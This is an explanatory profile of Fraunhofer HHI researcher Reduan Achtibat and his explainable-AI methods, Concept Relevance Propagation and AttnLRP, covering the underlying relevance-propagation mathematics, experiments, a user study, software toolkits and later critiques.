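# Reduan Achtibat and his explainable AI research at Fraunhofer HHI

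## Who is Reduan Achtibat, and what problem does he work on?

Reduan Achtibat is a doctoral researcher at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. He works on explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning concerned with why trained models give the answers they do. He is first author of the papers that introduced two methods in the field. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), from 2022, breaks a network's decision down into features people can recognise, such as fur or stripes in a photograph. AttnLRP, from 2024, is for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. It scores how much each piece of the input and each part inside the model contributed to an output. Both methods extend Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that passes a model's output score backwards, layer by layer, to divide it among the inputs.

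### Career and present role

The earliest paper under his name, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues' *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), introduced CRP. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in September 2023. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) followed with AttnLRP in February 2024, and it appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists six of his publications, the latest from a 2026 conference. On the two newest, he is a co-author and a colleague from his group is first author.

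In March 2026, Fraunhofer HHI still listed Achtibat as one of 26 researchers in its Explainable Artificial Intelligence group, below the group's two heads. On Bluesky in December 2025, he described himself as a PhD student at the institute, working on interpretability for language and vision. The group's page and his public profiles do not give his earlier degrees, his thesis topic or the date he joined the institute.

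He also publishes software on GitHub as rachtibat, where he lists two toolkits first, one for each method. He guided participants in using LRP on language models at *Theory Meets Practice #1*, a hands-on workshop in Berlin run by BLISS Berlin and dida, with 90 attendees.

### The group around him

Wojciech Samek heads the institute's AI department. He is a fellow of the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), which reports that he received his doctorate in machine learning from the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin in 2014 and is now a professor there. Sebastian Lapuschkin has led the explainable AI group since 2021 (Fraunhofer HHI, 2024). Both men are corresponding authors on the CRP and AttnLRP papers. Samek helped lead the team that introduced LRP in 2015, so Achtibat's two methods build on a method the department already had.

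His most frequent collaborator is Maximilian Dreyer. The CRP paper lists them as equal contributors, with Achtibat first, and Dreyer also co-authored AttnLRP. Dreyer is first author and Achtibat second on a 2023 paper that applied CRP to object detection. Fraunhofer HHI's *Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP)* includes this work among the method's uses.

In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, but this convention is loose. The journal version of the CRP paper provides firmer evidence in a statement of contributions, which lists Achtibat under conception and method, experimental design, data analysis, software and writing. The only other heading is supervision and funding, which lists Lapuschkin, Samek and their senior co-author Thomas Wiegand. Dreyer appears under the same five headings as Achtibat, so the statement doesn't show how the two divided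 the work. The CRP toolkit is in Achtibat's GitHub account and its citation lists him first, while the material for the paper's user study is in Dreyer's account. This suggests that Achtibat led the software and Dreyer led the study, though account ownership is weak evidence of who did what.

On 4 October 2023, Fraunhofer HHI (2023) presented CRP as "another milestone" by the scientists around Wiegand, Samek and Lapuschkin, in a press release that does not mention Achtibat. BIFOLD published the same text on its site and added the full author list, with his name first. Samek said in the release that earlier methods could show which pixels a model relied on but not why they mattered. The release compares this with a person looking at a black-and-white striped surface, who also needs to see legs, hooves and a tail to recognise a zebra. The institute also credits CRP with setting "an entirely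 new standard", though this is its assessment of its own work.

Lapuschkin closed by saying the team was "very excited to apply our new method to large language models like ChatGPT". To do that, LRP first needed new rules for the parts that set transformers apart, and AttnLRP supplied them four months later.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down rules for recognising a dog, and people can't work out what rules the network has learned by reading a list of several billion weights.

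In their work on CRP, Achtibat and colleagues mostly studied image-processing networks, which rely heavily on filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect the same pattern everywhere. Its output is called a channel, and the channel's values are high wherever the pattern occurs. Researchers often treat a channel as the detector of one concept, meaning a feature that people can recognise, such as an eye or a patch of fur. Achtibat and colleagues do the same for simplicity, but note that several filters may encode one concept together.

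A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention layers then move information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head determines how much every token draws on the others. Feed-forward layers process each token separately. A language model stacks many of these layers and outputs a score for every token that could come next.

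An attribution is a score for how much an input, or an internal part of a model, contributed to a particular output. An attribution map, or heatmap, shows these scores as colours over the input. Such maps have exposed shortcuts that models rely on. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes an image classifier that did well at finding horses because many of the horse pictures carried the same copyright watermark, a flaw its accuracy figures did not reveal. Researchers call such a cue a Clever Hans feature, after a Berlin horse that answered arithmetic questions correctly by watching the people around it.

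The watermark was an easy case, because anyone can see that a heatmap highlights lettering rather than an animal. More often the bright area covers something that plausibly matters, and the map doesn't show which feature of it the model used. If the pixels around a person's eyes affect a model's estimate of their age, the model may have picked up wrinkles, the size of the iris or the shape of the lids. The viewer has to guess, and the guess gets worse as the data gets less familiar. Fraunhofer HHI's *Human Understandable Explanations* points out that heatmaps work well on ordinary photographs, where everybody is an expert, but stop being informative when reading the data takes specialist knowledge.

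Another line of research studies what a model has learned in general. A researcher takes one channel and collects, or synthesises, the images that make it respond most strongly. If all of them contain fur, the channel probably detects fur. But this does not show whether fur affected the model's decision about a particular picture. Researchers call heatmaps local explanations because they concern one prediction, and they call the study of what channels encode global explanation. Achtibat's CRP work aimed to combine the two, so that a user could learn both where a network found its evidence and what that evidence was.

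### How Layer-wise Relevance Propagation works

LRP is a local method that a team under Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin and Samek developed in 2015. Fraunhofer HHI describes it as the first method to explain the decisions of neural networks systematically. That is generous, since the CRP paper cites work from 1995 on saliency maps, an older kind of heatmap. LRP was distinctive in how it tracked contributions to a network's output.

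The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network processes the input and the software keeps every intermediate value. The user then picks the output to explain, which need not be the network's actual answer. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer wise relevance propagation*, the method can produce a heatmap for any possible prediction, so one can ask what in a picture of a cat supports the label "dog". The score of the chosen output is the starting amount of relevance, LRP's name for its attribution score. The method then works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it.

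Write aᵢ for the value that unit i sends forward and wᵢⱼ for the weight on its connection to unit j. The contribution of i to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ, and the sum of all contributions to j is zⱼ. If j holds relevance Rⱼ, the amount it passes back to i is

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A unit that contributed a third of the sum receives a third of the relevance. A unit usually feeds several others, so its own relevance Rᵢ is the total relevance it receives from all of them.

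The fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to one for each unit j, so j passes on exactly the relevance it received, and the total is the same in every layer. This property, called conservation, lets a user read relevance as a share of the output score, and later researchers tend to emphasise it when they adopt the method. *CRANE* (2026), a technique for finding the neurons in a language model that serve a particular language, relies on the transformer version of LRP and gives conservation as its governing equation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its rules from AttnLRP and contrasts them with gradients, which measure how the output reacts to a tiny change in the input and may shrink or explode in a deep network.

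A small network illustrates the rule. Two pixels, each with the value 1, feed two channels. Channel A has weights 2 and 1, so its value is 2 + 1 = 3. Channel B has weights 0 and 1, so its value is 0 + 1 = 1. The output is A + B = 4.

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 4 at the output. Channel A supplied three quarters of the sum, so it gets 3, and channel B gets 1. Two thirds of A's value came from the first pixel and one third from the second, so A passes 2 to the first and 1 to the second. All of B's value came from the second pixel, so B passes its 1 there.

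| | Through channel A | Through channel B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second pixel | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both pixels | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Setting either pixel to zero lowers the network's output by 2, from 4 to 2, which equals the relevance LRP assigned to that pixel. The two values match because this example contains only weighted sums. In a real network, the functions between the layers can break the match. Conservation does not guarantee it either, because a rule that gave all 4 units of relevance to the first pixel would conserve relevance and still be wrong. Whether attributions match what a model actually relies on is a separate property called faithfulness, which researchers usually test by removing inputs and observing the output.

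The plain rule also works poorly when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives +10 from one side and −9 from the other. The sum is 1, so the fractions are 10 and −9, and one unit of relevance becomes ten units for and nine against. The total is still right, but the heatmap will be full of large, noisy values. Practitioners therefore combine several modified versions of the rule across the layers of a network. Some of these versions absorb a little relevance, as do the constant terms that many networks add to their sums, so in practice conservation often holds only approximately.

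The rule is harder to apply to attention because it needs fixed weights on the connections, and an attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The rule therefore doesn't specify how to split the credit between them. AttnLRP provides a way to do this.

The table shows the gap that CRP fills for image networks. An ordinary heatmap contains only the last column, where the two pixels have the same score. But all of the first pixel's relevance came through channel A, while half of the second's came through channel B. If A detected fur and B detected eyes, the two pixels would be different evidence for the same answer. LRP computes this split but then adds it up into a single score per pixel.

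## How does Concept Relevance Propagation show which concepts a network used?

Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the limits of heatmaps with a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the network relied on the stripe's colour, its shape or both, or how much the spotted feathers on the body counted. Maps for other species are no more informative, since nearly all highlight the head or upper body. CRP keeps apart the amounts that LRP adds together, and produces a separate map for each channel.

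### One map per channel

To explain the label "dog", ordinary LRP sets the starting relevance of every other label to zero, so the backward pass carries only evidence for or against "dog". CRP extends this step to channels inside the network. The user picks an output and a channel, such as "dog" and a channel that responds to fur. The backward pass runs as usual from the output to the layer that contains this channel, where the software sets the relevance of all the other channels to zero. The pass then continues under the ordinary LRP rules down to the pixels. The resulting map shows where fur counted as evidence for "dog".

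In symbols, the LRP rule gains one factor:

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × mⱼ × Rⱼ

Here mⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. A channel has one unit for every position in the image, and the mask keeps or drops all of them together. Users can also choose two channels at once. If both are in the same layer, relevance can pass through either. If they are in different layers, only relevance that passes through both reaches the pixels.

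In the earlier two-pixel network, keeping only channel A gives the map (2, 1), and keeping only channel B gives (0, 1). The two maps add up to the ordinary LRP map, (2, 2). Each map's total is its channel's contribution to the score, which is 3 for A and 1 for B.

The maps add up because the mask changes only the relevance. The forward-pass values stay the same, so each channel passes back exactly what it would in ordinary LRP. A CRP map therefore divides up the score that the network actually gave. Finding out what the network would do without a channel, such as one for fur, takes a separate experiment.

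Splitting the heatmap by channel can change how a user ranks the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary heatmap for a picture of a dog is brightest around the eye, but the fur channel has more total relevance than the eye channel. The fur channel's relevance is spread over most of the dog, so it looks faint at any one point, while the relevance of the eye and snout channels falls on a few pixels.

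A layer may have hundreds of channels, so by default the software ranks them by relevance and shows the top few. Achtibat and colleagues tested how reliable this ranking is in VGG-16, a standard image network. They used a version already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. For 250 images that the network classified with confidence, they switched off the 512 channels of a late layer one by one, starting with the most relevant. On average, the output had fallen by 85% after 14 channels and by 95% after 20. When they started with the least relevant channels, the output stayed high until only a handful remained.

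That is good evidence that the ranking finds channels the network depends on. But the test compared the ranking only with its reverse, so it does not show that relevance ranks channels better than a simpler measure would. On average, it took 100 channels to account for 95% of the relevance, far more than a reader would look through for a single picture.

### Choosing examples by relevance

A map for channel 187 is of little use unless the reader knows what the channel responds to. Activation Maximization, the usual way to find out, collects the images that make a channel respond most strongly. Relevance Maximization (RelMax), the paper's second contribution, instead collects the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction.

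The two can differ because a channel can respond strongly without affecting later units. Suppose a later unit subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. One picture gives the channels the values 5 and 6, so the unit outputs zero and passes no relevance back. Another picture gives them 3 and 1, so the unit outputs 2 and passes relevance back. Activation Maximization would rank the first picture higher for both channels, even though neither channel had any effect through this unit.

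Activation is at best a partial guide to what a network used. In one layer of a ResNet, another common type of image network, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation of a channel's units and their relevance. The correlation was 0.55 for a single strongly active unit compared across images.

The examples Activation Maximization selects also depend heavily on how the software ranks images. A channel produces a grid of values for each image, and the software can rank images by the grid's sum or its highest value. For one VGG-16 channel, RelMax selected pictures of bow ties and neckties with either ranking, as did Activation Maximization when it used the highest value. Ranking by summed activation selected round shapes and orange objects instead, because a sum favours patterns that fill the picture and a tie is small. Across the network's layers,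 the two RelMax rankings generally agreed with each other more than the two activation rankings did, which makes RelMax more stable. However, according to the paper, there is no clear way to measure which set of examples explains a channel better.

RelMax can also choose examples for one class at a time. The top examples for one channel were a mixture of objects, but when the researchers sorted them by class, they found strawberries, red-striped ambulances and the red combs of hens, which showed that the channel responds to red. To remove distractions, the software crops each example to the area the channel can respond to and blacks out the parts with little relevance. Because the scores start from the network's output, RelMax tends to choose pictures that the network classified confidently. Errors in LRP's relevance scores also lead to errors in the choice of examples.

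Fraunhofer HHI divides the work into a preparatory step, done once, and a step for each prediction. On a Titan RTX graphics card, collecting examples from 50,000 images for all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 took 21 minutes, and preparing the crops and masks took another 28. Explaining a prediction through its most relevant channels then took less than a second.

For the northern flicker, the top channels included two for dots, one for red spots and one for black eyes. The researchers chose these names after looking at the examples. A concept atlas divides the image into patches and colours each by its most relevant channel. On the flicker, the red-spot and black-eye channels dominate the head and the dot channels cover most of the upper body. The red-spot channel is also the second most relevant in the tail, where the bird has a thin red stripe that is easy to miss.

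A composition graph traces relevance from one channel back to the channels in earlier layers that fed into it. For a picture of a bee-eater, a channel that the researchers called "animal on branch" drew on channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Computing each branch of the graph takes a separate backward pass.

### The watermark on the safe

CRP's most practical use in the paper is finding Clever Hans features. The researchers took an ImageNet picture of a safe and a version of VGG-16 that classified it correctly. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They added up each channel's relevance within that band and looked at the filters with the highest totals. The Activation Maximization examples, such as spider webs and whiskers, suggested that these filters detected thin white strokes, but the RelMax examples mostly contained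 white lettering.

To see how much the watermark mattered, the researchers switched off the 20 most relevant filters in the band, one after another. The filters had helped the network recognise the safe, but they were not decisive, and the network also used other features. This is reassuring for that picture, but it doesn't show how the network recognises safes in general.

They then searched in reverse for other classes that relied on filter 361, one of the lettering filters. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks, some so faint that a person could easily overlook them. The network had learned one shortcut and used it for several classes. But the same filter also helped it recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. Deleting the filter would remove the shortcut, but it would also impair these legitimate uses, so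 the paper suggests correcting only the affected classes.

Other shortcuts had more influence on predictions. In a photograph that VGG-16 labelled "swimming trunks", the most relevant channels responded to bare skin, hair and water, and switching off the skin channels quickly lowered the network's confidence. A network trained to classify skin lesions had learned to use the colourful plasters found in many of the medical photographs. When the researchers copied a plaster's internal signal into 160 images without one, the score for a benign type of mole rose more than any other score. Replacing the plaster's signal with the signal for plain skin in 25 other images lowered the mole score. These experiments change the network's internal values and measure the result, so they are stronger evidence than a CRP map alone.

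### The user study

People who knew the method well did all these analyses. To find out whether it also helps others, Achtibat and colleagues ran a study in September 2022 with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants did not need a background in AI.

The researchers trained two versions of VGG-16. For the first, they added a thick black border only to pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border was a useful clue to the label. For the second, they added the border to every picture, so it gave no clue. In the pictures used for the study, cropping out the border lowered the first network's score for the correct class by 31% on average and changed the second's by less than 2%. The researchers therefore knew in advance which network relied on the border.

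Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and had to say each time whether the border had affected the prediction. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five methods. Besides CRP and LRP, they tested three widely used heatmap methods:

- Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as the image changes step by step from a blank baseline to the real picture.
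- SHAP hides different combinations of image patches and averages the effect on the output.
- Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

With CRP, participants correctly recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6%. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients, both close to guessing. The table gives overall accuracy and participants' ratings of how confident they were and how clear the explanations were.

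| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect their accuracy. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. CRP received the lowest clarity rating, though it was almost the same as Grad-CAM's. The paper's explanation is that CRP may have overwhelmed some participants with information. Even with CRP, participants wrongly judged that the border had an influence in more than a quarter of the cases where it had none.

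The comparison with LRP is the most informative because CRP divides up the same kind of relevance scores, so the 24-point difference in accuracy must come largely from what CRP adds to the display. Participants in the CRP group saw the four most relevant channels, each with its own map, example images and a short text label. Another AI system suggested the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. The other groups had no such labels. The study can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the maps and examples, and the labels may account for much of the difference.

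Participants also knew which artifact to look for. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether CRP would help people discover a flaw they hadn't been told about, which is harder and more useful. They write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. This is normal if they calculated the number beforehand, but if they kept adding people until the result was significant, their p-values, all below 0.0008, overstate the evidence. They don't say which they did, but a lead of 17 points over the next best method is large either way.

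### Does one channel stand for one concept?

People can understand CRP's explanations only if a channel corresponds to something they can name. The paper's simplifying assumption of one concept per channel can fail when several channels encode the same concept or one channel encodes several.

Achtibat and colleagues checked for duplicates by grouping filters that responded similarly to the same images. One group contained four filters whose example images all showed buttons or keys. CRP showed that the network used these filters differently, though their activations alone might have suggested a single "button" concept. For a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons (7 and 94) had positive relevance, and a filter for keyboard layouts (357) had negative relevance, meaning it counted against the label. For a laptop, the signs were reversed. The fourth filter, 446, had little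 relevance for either label but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

Channels that look redundant may therefore have different functions, and CRP can distinguish them. However, it cannot separate concepts that share a channel, because its mask keeps or drops the whole channel. In the paper, for example, filter 350 of a VGG-16 layer responds both to cars and to coarse patterns. Its strongest activations came from brightly coloured vehicles, bananas and artichokes, while the classes for which it was most relevant were alligators, limousines and crocodiles. CRP can produce one map for this filter, but not separate maps for cars and patterns.

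RelMax partly avoids this problem. If the network has labelled a picture "alligator", the user can ask for the filter's examples from that class alone, which should remove the cars. But the user must first suspect that the filter has more than one concept, and according to the paper, the top few examples may all illustrate one concept and hide the others.

The paper cites earlier research that found such mixed units to be rare in networks trained on ImageNet. Its own harder cases suggest that a channel can be hard to interpret without being an obvious mixture. In a picture of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the face, and three of them might have responded to the fur, the eye or both. In a network the researchers had fine-tuned to tell bird species apart, some channels had no clear meaning, probably because every example image showed a bird, often with several features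 in common. Adding ImageNet pictures to the examples made some of the network's channels easier to interpret. The researchers also found concepts more distinct in VGG-style networks than in ResNets, so the success of their VGG-16 examples may not carry over to other designs.

The mathematics also allows a concept to span several channels, so a user can select a group and compute one map for all of them. According to the paper, grouping should make explanations shorter and easier to read. Someone still has to decide which channels belong together, and the button filters show that similar activation is not a sufficient reason to merge them.

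### The zennit-crp toolkit

Achtibat's software for CRP and RelMax, zennit-crp, is written in Python for networks built with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. It uses the Zennit package for the LRP rules. The user chooses a layer, a channel and an output, and the toolkit returns the heatmap, along with the activations and relevance scores of any layers the user wants to record. It treats each channel as a concept unless the user supplies a different definition. It can also collect examples by activation for comparison with the RelMax examples.

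In March 2026, *Concept Relevance Propagation and Relevance Maximization*, the toolkit's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, still offered version 0.6.0, which the researchers used for the 2023 journal paper. The page describes the project as stable and under active development, but the lack of a newer release suggests that work has slowed. The documentation is unfinished, and plans for drawing composition graphs and running the software on computer clusters are still marked "coming soon". Zennit has advanced from version 0.4.6, which the paper used, to version 1.0.0 on PyPI.

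The code has a permissive open-source licence. By November 2024, 113 GitHub users had starred it on Achtibat's account, rachtibat, slightly more than had starred his newer transformer toolkit. CRP is also available outside Python, in a Julia package that implements both LRP and CRP, according to Ecosyste.ms' *RelevancePropagation.jl*.

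## How does AttnLRP trace a transformer's output back to its inputs and neurons?

The basic LRP rule works for weighted sums, which make up much of a transformer. Achtibat and colleagues kept the rule for most of these sums in AttnLRP, but it fails on three other operations: the softmax, the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalisation.

All three occur in or around attention. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score for that pair. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. Normalisation layers rescale each token's numbers to a standard size before or after attention.

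### Three rules for three operations

For scores x₁, x₂ and so on, the softmax weight of token i is

sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xₖ)

If all N scores are zero, every weight is still 1/N, so part of the output does not come from the scores. Earlier versions of LRP enforced conservation anyway, either by spreading this part evenly over the scores or by passing each weight's relevance straight back to the matching score. Both methods can assign relevance to a score of zero. LRP divides by that score at the next step back, and the result becomes extremely large. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both methods on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model from Meta, relevance values reached about ±10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

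AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a straight-line approximation at the actual scores. The approximation has a slope, which belongs to the scores, and a constant term, or bias, which belongs to none of them. If R′ᵢ is the relevance arriving at weight i, the score xᵢ receives

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × ΣR′)

and the bias absorbs the rest. Take the scores (2, 0), which give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and let relevance of (1, 0) arrive. The first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second gets 0, and the bias absorbs 0.76. Spreading that 0.76 evenly would have given 0.38 to the second score, which is zero. AttnLRP avoids this because it multiplies by the score, so a score of zero never receives any relevance.

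The drawback is that the inputs' relevance no longer adds up to the output score. Achtibat and colleagues treat the bias as an extra unit that keeps its share of the relevance, so the total is preserved by their accounting. But the bias may absorb nearly all the relevance when one weight is close to 1. Relevance can still travel through the values inside attention, but it could stop altogether at a model's final softmax, so they start the backward pass from the scores before that softmax.

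When attention weights multiply values, LRP can count the same relevance twice. Suppose a head gives two tokens the weights 0.75 and 0.25, and both have the value 4, so the output is 3 + 1 = 4. LRP can treat the weights as fixed and give the values 4 units of relevance, or treat the values as fixed and give the weights 4. Doing both turns 4 units into 8. AttnLRP first divides the relevance between the two products, 3 and 1, and then splits each share equally between weight and value, so the total stays at 4. The split is equal because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, which gives no reason to favor one over the other.

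Normalisation divides a token's numbers by a measure of their overall size. Doubling all of them leaves the result almost unchanged, so a linear approximation at the actual input assigns them almost no relevance in total and nearly all of it to the bias term. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. Ali and colleagues proposed this rule in 2022 as part of CP-LRP, the strongest earlier version of LRP for transformers, and the AttnLRP paper adds a derivation.

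CP-LRP avoids the softmax problem by treating the attention weights as constants. This is stable, but it sends all relevance through the values and none through the queries and keys, so CP-LRP can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens, need one more change because their heatmaps are noisy. AttnLRP uses the γ-rule in most of their linear layers. This older variant of LRP gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the sum. For contributions of +10 and −9, which nearly cancel, setting γ to 0.25 shrinks their relevance factors from 10 and −9 to about 3.6 and −2.6. Users have to tune γ for each model.

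### The tests of 2024

To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens one at a time by setting their internal representations to zero and recorded the model's score for its original prediction. They did this once starting with the most relevant tokens and once starting with the least relevant. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The measure is the average gap between the two curves, which is about zero for a random ranking.

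For question answering, they used SQuAD v2, a dataset in which the answer is a phrase in a given passage. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the most relevant token was in that phrase. The overlap score compares the phrase with all tokens that received positive relevance. Both measures assume that the model relied only on the answer phrase, which the paper concedes is not quite true.

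| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet (gap) | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia (gap) | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 (top-1) | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

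Gradient-weighted attention rollout multiplies attention weights by gradients, then combines them across layers. AtMan suppresses attention to each token in turn and measures the effect on the output.

AttnLRP had the best gap on Wikipedia text and the best top-1 accuracy on Mixtral, but in both cases its lead over rollout was much smaller than its lead over CP-LRP. On Mixtral, CP-LRP's accuracy was unusually low, while rollout's reached 0.91. AtMan had a better overlap score than AttnLRP on that model. On Flan-T5-XL, an older design with fewer of the difficult operations, AttnLRP and rollout tied at 0.94 and CP-LRP scored 0.91.

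Most of the improvement on the vision transformer came from the γ-rule. Adding it to CP-LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's other rules added only 0.13. The paper recommends leaving out the softmax rule for vision transformers when speed matters.

Rules for components other than attention also improved the results for language models. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, in which a routing layer sends each token to a few of several feed-forward blocks and, like attention, uses a softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules step by step, the attention rules raised Mixtral's top-1 accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70. New rules for the multiplications in the feed-forward layers raised it to 0.78, and those for routing raised it to 0.96, so more than half of the gain came from outside attention.

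Removing tokens also creates inputs unlike the model's training data, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Using both removal orders reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### The ice bear in the candy store

The backward pass assigns relevance to every neuron it crosses, so AttnLRP can also help find the parts of a model behind a particular answer. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant feed-forward neurons.

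The researchers examined the neuron in two ways. First, they collected the sentences from Wikipedia summaries that activated it most strongly and used AttnLRP to highlight the words responsible. The sentences were about cold temperatures. The researchers chose these examples by activation, a method the CRP paper had criticised for images. Second, they calculated which words the neuron makes more likely when it fires. These included "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

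For the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and", the most relevant neuron was number 5687 in layer 18, which makes words about sweets more likely. The researchers then switched off the cold neuron, strongly amplified the sweets neuron and asked about ice bears again. The model placed them in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness, number 4104 in layer 17, changed the answer to "desert".

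The experiment shows that these neurons can change the answer. It is weaker evidence that AttnLRP found the neurons the model normally depends on, because activating a sweets neuron strongly enough might make the model output "candy" regardless of what else is happening in the network. Comparing these neurons with ones chosen at random or by activation would have tested the ranking better.

### Cost and aims

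An AttnLRP explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, however long the text is. Perturbation methods that remove tokens one by one need a forward pass for each token, but they use less memory. AttnLRP needs the model's intermediate values, and even when the software recomputes some of them to save memory, memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of text, Achtibat and colleagues ran out of memory running AttnLRP on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, but the perturbation methods could still run.

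According to the paper's impact statement, developers can use AttnLRP to analyse and debug transformers and so reduce false outputs and biases. The statement lists healthcare and finance as fields where the law often requires an explanation. It also says that the method needs little computation, which should save energy and encourage wider use. The paper's experiments measure faithfulness and computation and demonstrate control over a few neurons, but they do not test whether using the method produces a less biased or more truthful model.

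### Relevance that belongs to a position

Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that AttnLRP and its predecessors assign this information no separate relevance. In models that add a position code to each token at the input, part of the relevance that arrives there belongs to the code, so a heatmap that counts only the token's share breaks conservation. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, position codes accounted for 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the total relevance.

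Many language models, including LLaMa, instead apply positions inside attention by rotating the queries and keys. The proof that conservation fails doesn't cover this case. Bakish and colleagues examine position codes inside attention with a toy model whose output depends only on token order. The older rules give every token a relevance of zero, which is a poor explanation of the output.

Their method, PA-LRP, keeps AttnLRP's rules for tokens and separately assigns relevance to positions in each layer. On a perturbation test with LLaMa 3 8B, PA-LRP scored 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP, and 0.562 on next-word prediction, compared with 0.559. Position relevance alone scored 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions. On DeiT, PA-LRP was clearly better when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, but AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons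 when they removed the most relevant first.

The omission is real, but these gains are modest, and not all of them come from counting positions. PA-LRP also adds up only positive contributions across layers. Without this step, its score on film reviews with LLaMa 2-7b fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, though it still beat AttnLRP on one of the two error measures.

### Equivalent formulas, different scores

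A second objection to the equal split is that relevance depends on how a network groups its multiplications. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying all three numbers at once, AttnLRP gives each number 8 units of relevance. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the other numbers get 6 each. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 instead. The result is 24 in every case, and setting any one number to zero always makes it zero.

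*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the two nested versions to prove that AttnLRP can explain identical functions differently. The paper also compares two small image classifiers that compute the same function but multiply queries, keys and values in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. These classifiers had no softmax. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order, so they can't be regrouped this way. The example still shows that relevance depends partly on how the network's computation is written.

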